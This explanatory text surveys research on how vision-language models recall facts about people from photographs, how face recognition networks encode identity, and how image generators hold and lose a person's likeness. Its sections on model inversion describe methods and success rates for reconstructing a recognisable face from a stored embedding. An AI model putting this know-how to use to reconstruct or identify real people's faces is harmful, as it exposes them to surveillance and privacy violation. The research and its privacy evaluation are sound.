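A prompt can also introduce a person without naming them. Vision-language models accept both images and text, so a user can upload a photograph of the actor Robin Williams and ask "Where was this person born?" The model has to recognise Williams before it can recall anything about him. It may have learned his face from pictures and his birthplace from text, so the question tests whether it has connected the two.

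Many of these models join two networks that developers first trained separately. In LLaVA, a widely studied family, one of them is an image encoder such as CLIP, the model with a neuron for Donald Trump. The encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, and an adapter converts these into the format of a language model's embeddings. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, write this step as

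H = W × Z

where Z holds the encoder's vectors, W is the adapter and H holds the resulting image tokens. The language model then processes the image tokens together with the tokens of the question. Developers of "native" models, such as Gemma 3, instead train on images and text together from the start.

When a question names Robin Williams, MLPs in the early layers add facts about him at the last token of his name. When the question comes with a photograph instead, those layers receive only image tokens, which may not yet identify him.

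### The same question with a name and with a picture

To measure the difference, Cohen and colleagues built PopVQA, a set of pictures of 15,395 celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos. They first asked each model to name the subject of every picture and kept only the subjects it named correctly. They then asked each factual question in two forms, such as "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" and, with his picture, "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?" If a model does worse on the second form, it is probably not because it failed to recognise the subject.

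The table gives the results for celebrities. SigLIP is an image encoder similar to CLIP.

| Model | Celebrities named correctly | Accuracy with the name | Accuracy with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 294 | 54.3% | 34.2% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 128 | 37.9% | 27.8% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 136 | 45.4% | 30.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 415 | 74.2% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 1,240 | 54.4% | 41.8% |

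Averages over all types of subject can hide the gap for people. Qwen2-VL's overall accuracy was only 4.3 percentage points lower with pictures. Its accuracy fell by 1.5 points on landmarks and rose by 16.8 points on paintings, probably because a painting contains clues to some of the answers. Photographs of people can contain clues too. A French team shirt suggests that the player wearing it speaks French, so a model may get some answers right from generic knowledge, without recognizing the person.

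*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap, but its questions were about general categories such as beetles and trains, as well as food, landmarks and handwritten digits, not named individuals. Averaged over seven models, 52.87 percent of answers exactly matched the correct one when the question gave the name, and 23.85 percent when it gave the picture. When partial matches also counted, the figures were 84.70 and 42.05 percent. The gap was widest for digits. The models answered 98.66 percent of sums such as 5 plus 17 correctly when both numbers were in the text, but only 31.28 percent when one number was in a picture, although they had identified the digit correctly.

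The two studies selected questions differently, so their results don't show that models handle faces better than landmarks or digits. Ashok and colleagues dropped questions that a model got wrong even with both the name and the picture, which raises the score for names. They also dropped questions that the model got right with a meaningless image, which lowers the score for pictures.

### Recognising someone too late

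Cohen and colleagues suggest that the models use so many layers to recognize the person that too few remain to recall facts about them. Consistent with this, when asked for the spouse, parent or child of the person in a picture, the models often named the person in the picture instead.

To find out at which layer the identity leaves the image tokens, the researchers ran a model on two pictures and copied the image-token vectors from one run into the other at a chosen layer. In one example, they replaced the vectors for a photograph of LeBron James with those for the Spotify logo. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, always named the new subject when they made such swaps at layer 14 or earlier. From about layer 20 it mostly named the original one, so by then the identity had reached the positions where the model forms its answer. The change came at about layer 17 in LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP and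 layer 24 with CLIP.

In another experiment, the researchers stopped the question and answer positions from attending to the picture, starting with the first layer and blocking one more each time. For a photograph of Donald Trump, LLaVA-1.5-7B still named him with four layers blocked. With five blocked, it no longer named him but still described a man in a suit at a microphone who appeared to be a public speaker or a politician. With nearly every layer blocked, it described a businessman called "Mike", which is presumably its default answer about a man when it can't use the picture. Single examples like this are noisy, though. For a photograph of LeBron James, the name disappeared and then briefly came back as the researchers blocked more layers.

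Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, compared 14 models on questions about subjects they had recognised, again using either the name or the picture. Eleven did worse with pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19 percent with pictures, while its underlying language model had scored 30 percent with names before being trained on images. Gemma 3 12B scored 40 percent both ways. Tests with linear probes suggested that late recognition was the reason for the gap. The probes could identify the subject of a picture from the early layers onwards in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy, but did poorly until the middle or late layers in three LLaVA models. The probes distinguished 50 kinds of object, so they don't show when these models recognise individual faces.

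The researchers then tried to repair the three LLaVA models. For questions that a model got wrong from a picture but its original language model got right from a name, they copied the early MLP outputs for the name into the run with the picture. This corrected 35 percent of the answers, compared with 16 percent when they copied the outputs to random positions. The result supports the idea that these models lack something the early MLPs normally supply. However, the researchers chose the position for the copied outputs by how much it favoured the original language model's answer, which was the correct one, so the comparison with random positions probably overstates how well the repair works.

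One of Cohen and colleagues' results fits the explanation less well. They froze the image tokens in the two LLaVA-MORE models after an early layer and counted the subjects the models could still name as recognised early. If late recognition causes the gap, the gap should be smaller for these subjects, but it was larger. With CLIP it was 18.2 points for subjects recognised early and 15.4 for the others, and with SigLIP it was 18.3 and 17.0. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an identity can be present in the image tokens early and still reach the rest of the prompt late.

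When given the name, the models were also more accurate about subjects they recognised early, which left more room for a gap between name and picture. Early recognition helps a little if we measure accuracy with the picture as a share of accuracy with the name. With CLIP, that share is 59 percent for subjects recognised early and 55 percent for those recognised late. With SigLIP, the shares are 56 and 50 percent.

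The most direct evidence about a face comes from *VLMs Need Words* by Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), who gave Gemma 3 12B a picture of the singer Jungkook. At each layer, they converted the vector at an image token into its most likely word. The words were unrelated to the picture until about layer 30. "Jungkook" appeared around layer 34, and "BTS", the name of his group, appeared later. This is the expected order, with recognition before recall. But probes identified objects from the start in this same model, and converting vectors into words works poorly in early layers. Recognition may therefore already be complete by layer 34, where the identity may only be turning into a name.

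### Is the bottleneck recognition or recall?

Studies that keep only recognised subjects can't show how often recognition fails. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, kept every subject. They tested four recent models that write out their reasoning before answering, using 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, a benchmark about the subjects of pictures. They used another language model to judge, from the reasoning behind each wrong answer, whether the tested model had mistaken the subject for something else.

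On average, it had done so in 76.3 percent of the errors. When the researchers replaced the picture with the subject's name, the models answered 84.9 percent of these questions correctly. Multiplying the two figures suggests that supplying the name would fix about 65 percent of all errors. Min and colleagues conclude that recognition is the main bottleneck, but they give no separate figures for people.

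This is compatible with the earlier findings. PopVQA contains roughly 9,800 celebrities, of whom LLaVA-1.5-7B named 3 percent and Qwen2-VL 13 percent. Recognition was therefore the more common failure there too, but the comparison deliberately excluded cases where it failed. The newer models can also compensate for late recognition by writing a name such as "Robin Williams" in their reasoning, which the early layers can then process as they would any other text. Venhoff and colleagues had already found that asking models to reason first usually helped more with pictures than with names. It raised Pixtral-12B's accuracy with pictures from 36 to 48 percent, but LLaVA-1.5-7B's fell by one percentage point.

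Min and colleagues also studied what helps a model recognise a subject. They define an entity-recall clue as a distinctive visual detail that prompts recall of the subject, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting. They took questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time, chose a failed attempt, and inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning just before the first wrong name. A clue raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. A clue inserted after the wrong name still raised accuracy by 7.2 points.

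A more capable model, given the correct answer, proposed the clues, and the researchers kept only those that let another model name the subject without seeing the picture. For a photograph of Michael Jordan, the number 23 on a Chicago Bulls shirt might qualify. A model could identify him from that description without knowing his face. A plain portrait may offer no such clue, and in another benchmark the researchers found clues in only 30.4 percent of the pictures.

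Training two small models to look for clues, using only questions that asked for the subject's name, raised their accuracy on factual questions by 2.0 and 1.6 points. Better recognition therefore let the models access facts they had already stored.

A model can evidently learn to name what it sees without connecting the picture to the facts it has stored under that name. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) edited models to recognise things such as regional musical instruments and dishes. The edited models usually named the thing in a picture correctly but rarely used what they knew about it to answer other questions. If faces work the same way, an engineer could teach a model to name the person in a photograph without enabling it to recall that person's biography from the photograph.

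### Telling the failures apart

A model that fails to answer a question about someone in a picture may not have recognised them, or it may have recognised them but failed to retrieve the facts needed to answer. It may also have learned in training to refuse to identify people from their faces.

Developers can directly train models to refuse questions about a person in a picture. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024) includes a method that trains models on replies such as "I cannot comment on the individual featured in the image." Such training could explain why, in *MMPB* (2025), GPT-4o answered "Unknown" when asked whether a particular person was in a picture, even after it had received a labelled picture of that person. GPT-4o attributed its answer to training that discouraged it from linking names to faces, but a model's account of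 its training is weak evidence.

Refusal rates also vary widely between models. In *VISTA* (2026), which concerns describing and judging people rather than naming them, Phi-3.5-Vision refused 49 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the demographic group in the picture. Qwen2-VL refused 35 to 51 percent of the time, and four other models refused at most 2.2 percent.

The table shows the result that each cause should produce, assuming that the model has stored the fact in question.

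| Test | Not recognised | Facts not reached | Trained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask who is in the picture | Wrong name or "I don't know" | Right name | Refusal |
| Give the name and ask for the fact | Right answer | Right answer | Usually the right answer |
| Ask for the name first, then the fact | Little help | Often helps | Refusal |
| Look for the name in the activations | Absent | Present | Present, if the model knows the face |

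An accuracy score alone would not distinguish these cases. Cohen and colleagues' first step, for example, would exclude both a model's refusal to name a famous face and its failure to recognise an obscure one. *MultiPriv* (2025), a privacy benchmark, avoids part of this problem by recording clear refusals separately from attempted answers, right or wrong. Confident answers also need checking, because a fluent biography of the wrong person should count as a failure of recognition, as it does for written names in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*.

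A model may also decline to name someone because that person wasn't in its training data. Researchers could check this by mixing photographs of famous people with computer-generated faces. If a model declines equally often for both but readily names landmarks, training against identifying people is the likelier cause. If it declines only for the generated faces, it probably doesn't recognise them. Finding a famous person's name in the activations during a refusal would be stronger evidence that the model had recognised the face, but none of these studies reports such a test.

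That test would have to check for the name, because a model can distinguish faces it can't name. Shahgir and colleagues showed models a face and asked which of four others belonged to the same person. All the faces were of East Asian men, so the models couldn't use sex or ethnicity to choose. Qwen3-VL 8B chose correctly 83.9 percent of the time for celebrities it recognised and 65.7 percent for invented people. Guessing would give 25 percent. When the researchers compared the model's internal vectors for the faces instead of using its answers, the scores were 92.8 and 74.1 percent. The activations therefore held information about what makes a stranger's face distinctive, even though the model had no name or biography for that person.

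## How face recognition networks encode identity

Developers train face recognition networks to tell whether two photographs show the same person. Vision-language models can often do this too, even for strangers they cannot name. A face recognition network turns each photograph into an identity embedding, a vector, typically of 512 numbers, that is similar across photographs of one person and different for different people. To compare two photographs, a system computes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings and declares a match if the cosine is above a threshold. The network needs no names or biographies, and it can compare photographs of people who were not in its training data.

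### Learning to separate people

One way to train such a network is to show it three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. Training adjusts the network until the angle between the matching pair is smaller than the other angle by a set margin. The number of possible triplets grows so fast with the size of the collection that training on them becomes slow and difficult. The alternative is to make the network classify each photograph as one of the people in the training set. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, introduced a popular version of this method, which trains the network to minimise

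loss = −log(A / (A + B))

A = exp(s × cos(θ(y) + m))

B = the sum of exp(s × cos θ(j)) over every other training identity j

The network has one weight vector for each person in the training set. θ(j) is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the weight vector for person j. Both vectors are scaled to length 1, so only their directions matter. The person in the photograph is y. The margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The scale s is 64, which makes the loss sensitive to small differences between angles.

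Suppose the training set contains only Alice and Bob, and a photograph of Alice lies 40 degrees from her weight vector and 60 degrees from Bob's. Without the margin, the photograph scores 64 × cos 40° = 49.0 for Alice and 64 × cos 60° = 32.0 for Bob. The network already classifies it correctly, so training on it would barely change the network. With the margin, the angle used to compute Alice's score in the loss rises to about 69 degrees, which lowers her score to 23.3, below Bob's.

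| Angle to Alice's vector | Angle to Bob's vector | Loss without margin | Loss with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 60° | below 0.0000001 | 8.70 |
| 25° | 60° | below 0.0000001 | 0.003 |

The margin therefore keeps pulling Alice's photographs together even after the network can distinguish her from Bob. The loss becomes small only when each photograph is clearly more than 29 degrees closer to her vector than to his. In Deng and colleagues' training runs, the angle between a photograph and the correct vector started at around 90 degrees and ended at around 30.

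### Discarding the training people

A face recognition network trained on MS1MV2, which has photographs of 85,000 people, learns a weight vector of 512 numbers for each person, or about 43.5 million numbers in total. Each vector acts as a centre for that person's photographs. The vectors come close to a localist code, although 85,000 vectors in 512 dimensions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

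After training, Deng and colleagues discard the weight vectors and keep only the part of the network that computes embeddings. The remaining network can't identify a photograph as one of the people it was trained on, but it can still compare faces. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, it was right 99.83 percent of the time, compared with 97.27 percent for individual humans. On a version with large age gaps between the photographs, it scored 95.45 percent and the humans scored 82.32 percent.

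They also measured angles for a network trained on CASIA-WebFace, a smaller collection of about 10,000 people. A training person's average embedding was about 66 degrees from that of the most similar other person. For people in LFW, the angle was 67 degrees. LFW contains fewer people, which makes close neighbours less likely, but the network evidently spaces new faces about as widely as those it was trained on.

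A face recognition network keeps its explicit record of the people it was trained on in a separate layer, so an engineer can delete that record without losing the network's general ability to tell people apart. Few networks separate the two so cleanly. In a language model, the facts about a person and the machinery for using them are spread through the same layers. But the face recognition network learned its general ability from individuals, and its remaining layers may still contain traces of them.

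### What remains of the training people

Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, looked for such traces by testing one network with and without people from its training data. They set the threshold to allow a chosen rate of false matches, such as one in a million comparisons between different people, and counted how many genuine matches the network missed. The network had trained on WebFace42M, a collection of face images of about two million people. An automated search flagged 88.6 percent of the people in one test set as also being in WebFace42M.

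When the researchers removed the flagged people from the test, the rate of missed matches rose 3.6-fold at a threshold allowing one false match in 10,000 comparisons, and 13.9-fold at one in a million. Removing the same number of people at random did not have this effect. The threshold depends on the most similar pairs of different people, and training had made the network's representations of people in the training data less similar to one another. Including those people in the test let the researchers use a lower threshold, so the network missed fewer genuine matches.

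The network therefore appears to process the people it was trained on differently from strangers, even without their weight vectors. But the people left in the test may also have been harder to recognise. Most of the names in the test set's source also appear in WebFace42M, so the people whose names don't may have poor or mislabelled photographs, and random removal does not control for this.

An earlier experiment avoids the problem by changing the training set. In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained networks on equally large sets of photographs that either did or did not include people from the test. According to Dai and colleagues, including them raised accuracy by between 0.04 and 1.01 percentage points, with larger gains on harder tests. These differences are small because average accuracy depends mostly on easy pairs, while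 Dai and colleagues looked at the most confusable ones. Together, the two studies suggest that the embedding network retains some information about individual people, but that its ability to compare faces mostly does not depend on those people being in the training data.

The 2024 study also found many LFW identities in MS1MV2, although Deng and colleagues had reported removing people who appeared in both. Their 99.83 percent accuracy on LFW therefore probably slightly overestimates how well the network recognizes people who weren't in its training data.

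### What else an embedding carries

Training rewards the network for ignoring what varies between photographs of one person and keeping what distinguishes people. Sex usually stays the same across a person's photographs and distinguishes them from about half of other people, so an embedding should carry information about it. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) cites earlier work that extracted sex, age and race from embeddings. An identity embedding therefore contains information about traits that many people share, much as the two-unit code for Michael Jordan represented him by his profession and sex.

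Face recognition networks are trained to ignore pose and age, but Deng and colleagues found that differences in either still widened the angle between the embeddings of two photographs of the same person. Some networks also encode image quality in the length of the embedding. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (Wu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses the length of embeddings from one such network, MagFace, to measure the quality of face images. ArcFace scales every embedding to the same length before comparing it, so length cannot affect its decisions.

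A trait can be readable from a face's embedding but have little effect on how similar that embedding is to others. In an extended version of *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2021) reconstructed faces from embeddings, and some appeared to be of the wrong sex. People could easily see the error, but the embeddings of the reconstructed and original faces were still very similar, so other features evidently outweighed sex in those comparisons.

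### Training on people who do not exist

Researchers can train networks on generated faces to test whether learning face recognition requires images of real people. Early attempts did poorly. The survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 74.75 percent for networks trained on SynFace, an early synthetic dataset, compared with 94.79 percent for networks trained on CASIA-WebFace, which contains images of real people.

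Wu, Singh and colleagues closed this gap with a generator that turns embeddings into faces. They drew random vectors, kept those far enough apart to count as different people, and generated several images of each person by adding a little noise to that person's vector. They then trained recognition networks on the images and tested them on real faces. The table shows average accuracy on five standard tests and on a separate test of identical twins, where guessing is right half the time. The VFace collections are synthetic, and the other two are real.

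| Training set | Images | Five standard tests | Identical twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFace10K | 0.5 million | 93.89% | 49.78% |
| VFace100K | 4 million | 94.88% | 50.00% |
| VFace300K | 12 million | 94.93% | 50.15% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 0.49 million | 94.79% | 54.17% |
| WebFace4M | 4 million | 97.23% | 64.20% |

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and Ouédraogo (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, describe synthetic training as rivalling training on real photographs. Their synthetic collection did outperform the real photographs in CASIA-WebFace, but it needed about eight times as many images to do so. When the synthetic and real collections each had four million images, the real one was still 2.35 percentage points ahead. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) similarly found that synthetic collections outperformed some real ones but not the largest.

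Networks trained on synthetic people can't tell twins apart. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because the generator starts from vectors with a cosine similarity of at most 0.3, so no two synthetic people look as alike as siblings often do. The networks did much better on unrelated people who look alike, scoring 93.03 percent when trained on VFace300K, compared with 95.10 percent for CASIA-WebFace, so the weakness may be specific to very close resemblance.

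A network can therefore learn to tell real people apart without training on photographs of any real person. Real people still contributed indirectly, because the generator learned from WebFace4M's photographs of about 200,000 people, and its input embeddings during training came from a network trained on another 360,000 identities. Wu and colleagues discarded generated images that were too similar to anyone in WebFace4M, so the synthetic people are unlikely to be simple copies. But the generator learned from real people how faces vary, and the recognition network learned this in turn from the generated images. A stricter experiment would use faces from a generator built without photographs, such as a hand-made 3D model.

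### Two kinds of inversion

Inversion is the attempt to recover a face from what a recognition network has stored. Researchers use the term for two problems, which *DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes as closed-set and open-set inversion.

In closed-set inversion, the target is a person from the training data of a classifier. The goal is to find an image x that minimises

−log P(y | x) + λ × R(x)

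P(y | x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to person y from the training set, given image x. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less like a natural face, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Any information about y's appearance must come from the classifier's weights, except what the penalty supplies.

In open-set inversion, the target is an embedding e that a system computed earlier from someone's photograph. The goal is to find a natural-looking face x that maximises

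cos(F(x), e)

where F is the embedding network. The person need not have been in the training data, so the information that distinguishes them is in e, and the network's weights only determine what e means.

Successful closed-set inversion is therefore evidence that the network has retained information about a specific person it was trained on. Successful open-set inversion shows that the network's general description of faces is detailed enough to single out someone it was not trained on. Discarding ArcFace's weight vectors removes the usual target of closed-set inversion but does nothing to prevent open-set inversion. Deleting a stored embedding removes the usual target of open-set inversion, but closed-set inversion remains possible.

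The extended *ArcFace* paper tested closed-set and open-set inversion on one network, without a separate image generator. For closed-set inversion, the researchers reconstructed the faces of 5,000 people in the training set from their weight vectors. They used a second, more powerful network to compare the results with real photographs of the same people, and the average cosine similarity was 0.62. For open-set inversion, they reconstructed all 13,233 photographs in LFW, a separate test set, from their embeddings, and the average similarity was 0.58. The results were only slightly better for people in the training set, although the two groups of photographs also differ in other ways.

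### Why the choice of judge matters

A reconstruction can get a high score from the target network without looking like the person, because the search selects for the score alone and some high-scoring images exploit quirks of that network. Another network is unlikely to have all the same quirks, so if it also matches the image to the person, the image probably contains some accurate information about their face.

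Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues tested this on two networks, ArcFace and FaceNet, in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025). They attempted a harder variant of open-set inversion, using only a network's similarity scores. They replaced one photograph in each matching pair with its reconstruction, so the judge had to match the reconstruction to a different photograph of the person. The table also includes the LFW result from the extended *ArcFace* paper. AgeDB-30 is a test with large age gaps.

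| Reconstructions | Accuracy with the target as judge | Accuracy with another network as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, LFW | 97.75% | 93.30% |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues, ArcFace target, LFW | 99.78% | 92.23% |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues, FaceNet target, LFW | 99.07% | 95.80% |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues, ArcFace target, AgeDB-30 | 98.10% | 82.00% |

The target's scores are almost as high as for real photographs, and the other network's are always lower. These percentages also make the reconstructions look better than they are. In Razzhigaev and colleagues' test, the pairs showing different people still contain two real photographs. If these make up half the pairs and the judge gets them all right, an accuracy of 92.23 percent means it rejected about 15 percent of the reconstructions.

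As the search went on, the similarity score from ArcFace, the target, kept rising long after FaceNet's had levelled off, so the gap between them widened. Wang and colleagues likewise found that pushing the target's similarity very close to 1 made other networks less likely to accept the reconstructions as a match. They report success rates of 84.42 to 92.87 percent against systems designed to resist inversion.

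Han and colleagues tested their reconstructions on four other networks. For one target, the success rate averaged 83.7 percent but ranged from 65.7 to 99.2 percent depending on the network used for testing. They set each network's threshold so that it would wrongly match one in a hundred pairs of different people. Dai and colleagues saw their largest effect at a far stricter threshold of one in a million, and a stricter threshold would lower Han and colleagues' success rates.

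Papers on closed-set inversion usually test reconstructions with a second classifier trained on the same people, and many report success rates above 90 percent. This test is unreliable if the second classifier is too similar to the target network. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) gave such classifiers reconstructions that did not resemble the target person. In one test, two classifiers still identified 89.04 and 73.95 percent of them as the target. When the researchers instead paired ordinary photographs of other people with randomly chosen targets, the classifiers matched only 0.94 and 0.22 percent. The classifiers must have shared some of the target network's idiosyncrasies. Ho and colleagues found high rates of false success across 27 combinations of method, network and data, so many published figures probably overstate how much a classifier reveals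 about the people in its training data.

One proposal is to use multimodal language models as judges instead, because they have not learned the same classification task, but these models sometimes fail to match two pictures of a stranger. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) points out that a classifier can also miss facial structure that a person would recognise. It therefore scores the same reconstructions with two classifiers, one trained to rely more on visible facial structure. Agreement between several dissimilar networks, each comparing the reconstruction with new photographs of the person, is better evidence than any single score. Human judges can then check whether the resemblance is visible.

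The second network in the extended *ArcFace* paper is only partly independent of the target network by this standard. Both were trained with the same loss, on datasets that drew on the same original collection of celebrity photographs. FaceNet differs more from ArcFace, so Razzhigaev and colleagues' 92.23 percent is stronger evidence than the extended paper's similar 93.30 percent.

### How much comes from the image generator

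Many recent inversion methods use a pretrained image generator to keep the results realistic, but much of the reconstructed face could then come from the generator rather than the embedding. If an embedding revealed only that someone was a bearded man of about 50, a good generator could still produce a realistic portrait by filling in the skin texture, ears and hairline from what it learned about faces in general. A realistic reconstruction would then be poor evidence that the embedding describes an individual.

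The objection is right that a realistic picture requires general knowledge of faces, even when there is no separate generator. In the extended *ArcFace* paper, the only aid to reconstruction was the averages and spreads of activations that the recognition network had stored during training. These describe the training faces collectively, with no separate record of any one person. Without them, the reconstructions looked clearly unnatural.

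A control by Han and colleagues helps to show whether the generator's ability to draw faces also accounts for the match to a particular person. Their generator takes embeddings from one particular recognition network, so they trained a small network to translate other networks' embeddings into that form. For one target, the success rate was 83.7 percent with the translated embedding and 7.5 percent with the untranslated one. The generator was equally good at drawing faces in both cases, so the difference must come from the information in the embedding.

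This control doesn't show how specific that information is. An untranslated embedding may produce a face of the wrong sex or age, so getting only general traits such as these right might have raised the success rate above 7.5 percent. A stricter control would use the embedding of a different person of the same sex, age and ethnicity. If the judges rarely matched the resulting faces to the target, the target's own embedding must carry more than those traits.

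Razzhigaev and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to a generator because they used a much simpler model of faces. Their method represents every image as an average face plus a weighted sum of 1,024 fixed patterns called eigenfaces, which they calculated from a public collection of photographs:

face ≈ average face + c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + c₁₀₂₄e₁₀₂₄

The e's are the patterns and the c's are the weights, and the search can change only the weights. The patterns capture how faces vary in general, but they cannot add plausible details as a modern generator can. FaceNet's accuracy on the results was still 92.23 percent, so the similarity scores must have supplied much of the information that distinguished the person.

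The results are also harder to interpret because Han and colleagues tested their method on celebrities. Their generator is built on a text-to-image model, which may already have learned some of the celebrities' likenesses. If so, an embedding that only roughly indicated a well-known actor might be enough for the generator to reproduce that actor's face. Repeating the test with people who have no photographs online would rule this out.

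## How image generators hold and lose a person's likeness

An image generator that has learned a celebrity's likeness can draw a recognisable picture of that person from the name alone. Most research on removing a likeness from a generator uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022 that was trained on captioned pictures from the web. It is a diffusion model, so it makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps.

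### From a name to a face

Suppose the prompt is "a photo of Barack Obama waving". CLIP's text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token. In this encoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, *TEA*, 2026), so the vector at "waving" can carry information about Obama but the vector at "photo" cannot.

A second network, the U-Net, makes the picture. At each step it receives the noisy picture and the text vectors, and estimates which part of the picture is noise. The generator removes some of that noise and repeats the process, often 30 to 50 times.

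The text influences the picture through cross-attention, where the queries come from regions of the picture and the keys and values come from the text vectors. A region where a face is forming may place most of its weight on "Obama", so that word's value has to carry enough information about him for the U-Net to draw his face rather than a generic man's.

The U-Net learns to do this by predicting the noise that developers have added to captioned photographs. When a caption names Obama, the U-Net can better separate his face from the noise if its weights encode his appearance, so training favors weights that do.

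### A photograph, a likeness or a generic face

A generated picture that seems to show a particular person may be a near-copy of a training photograph, a reproducible likeness, or a generic face. A near-copy keeps the pose and background of the original photograph. Carlini and colleagues found in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) that Stable Diffusion can produce near-copies of some photographs, mostly ones that appeared many times in its training data. With a reproducible likeness, the generator can place the same recognisable face in new poses and settings. A generic face only fits what the prompt suggests. Given the name of an unknown Swedish woman, a generator might draw a blonde woman who looks no more like her than like thousands of others.

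Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing the prompt and the starting noise. A memorised photograph keeps its composition, a likeness keeps only the face, and a generic face changes from one picture to the next. In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026), Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues used ArcFace embeddings to compare the faces that Stable Diffusion drew for the same name with three different prompt templates. The average similarity ranged from about 0.15 to 0.66 across people. At 0.15 the face is barely stable, so there is little likeness to erase. A high score means that the face is stable, but the generator could be drawing the same wrong face every time.

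### How many pictures a likeness takes

*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma et al., 2024) estimates how many training pictures a generator needs before it can imitate a person's likeness or an artist's style. For each person, Verma and colleagues counted the pictures in the training data and measured how closely generated faces matched the real one. They then ordered people by picture count and looked for the point where similarity rose sharply. Their estimates ranged from roughly 200 pictures to 600 or 700, depending on the model and on whether they tested faces or styles.

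The estimate was made without retraining a generator on different numbers of pictures of the same person, which would have been very expensive. It therefore assumes that people with many pictures are not easier to imitate for some other reason. Celebrities' pictures might be sharper or have more accurate captions, for example, which would make a simple count misleading. The threshold is also an average, so a generator may still have learned the face of someone with 150 pictures.

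A generator can also learn to draw a new person without changing its weights. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal et al., 2022) introduced a method for this called textual inversion. The user supplies three to five pictures and invents a word for what they show. Training then adjusts only that word's embedding, until prompts containing the word help the frozen network predict the noise added to those pictures. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embedding has just 768 numbers.

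The U-Net must already encode how skin, eyes and lighting look, because 768 numbers are too few to hold that information. The learned vector only has to specify which face to draw, much as an identity embedding specifies a face without containing a picture of it. This suggests that most of what a generator uses to draw a particular person is generic. However, Gal and colleagues acknowledge that their method often captures the gist of a subject but misses its precise shape. People notice small errors in faces, so the method can work well enough for a distinctive vase but still produce someone who only resembles the person in the pictures.

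### Retraining a name

Engineers who want a generator to stop drawing a celebrity can retrain the U-Net's response to the name. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from 2023, makes the name push the picture away from the person. In the form that Ye, Cheng and colleagues give in *T2VUnlearning* (2025), the training target and the loss are

target = ε(x, t) − η × (ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t))

loss = average of ‖target − ε′(x, c, t)‖²

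Here x is the noisy picture at step t, and c is the name. The original network's noise estimate is ε(x, c, t) with the name and ε(x, t) without a prompt. The retrained network's estimate is ε′, and η sets the strength of the erasure.

Suppose the original network estimates one number in the picture as 0.20 without a prompt and 0.24 with the prompt "Barack Obama", so the name adds 0.04. With η = 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16, so the name now lowers the estimate by 0.04 instead of raising it. With η = 0, the target would be 0.20, and the name would have no effect.

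Related methods train the network to respond to "Barack Obama" as it originally responded to "a man". Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, extend this by training on the name in many settings. They might train the network to respond to "Barack Obama waving" as it originally responded to "a man waving". They argue that a name on its own represents the person too narrowly, and that its vector overlaps more with those of similar people.

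Unified Concept Editing (UCE) skips the retraining and calculates new matrices for cross-attention directly. Let W be the matrix that turns text vectors into keys or values. The method chooses the new matrix W′ that minimises

Σ ‖W′e − Wa‖² + Σ ‖W′p − Wp‖²

where e is the vector for a name to erase, a is the vector for its substitute, and p is the vector for a name to keep. Ordinary algebra gives the best W′ in about two seconds. Like ROME in a language model, UCE rewrites what a matrix returns for a particular input, so it can also affect people whose vectors are similar.

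Such side effects are harder to avoid when erasing many names. MACE, short for mass concept erasure, trains a small add-on module for each person and then combines the modules with a loss designed to limit interference between them.

### Changing what the text encoder passes on

Other methods alter the text vectors before they reach the U-Net. In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), Tian, Nan and colleagues apply an SAE to these vectors. They find the features most active for the target's name, discard any that are also active for the concepts they want to keep, and suppress the rest. In a hypothetical example, Obama's name activates features for politicians, men in suits and Obama himself. If Joe Biden is among the concepts to keep, the method suppresses only the last feature, because Biden's name also activates the other two.

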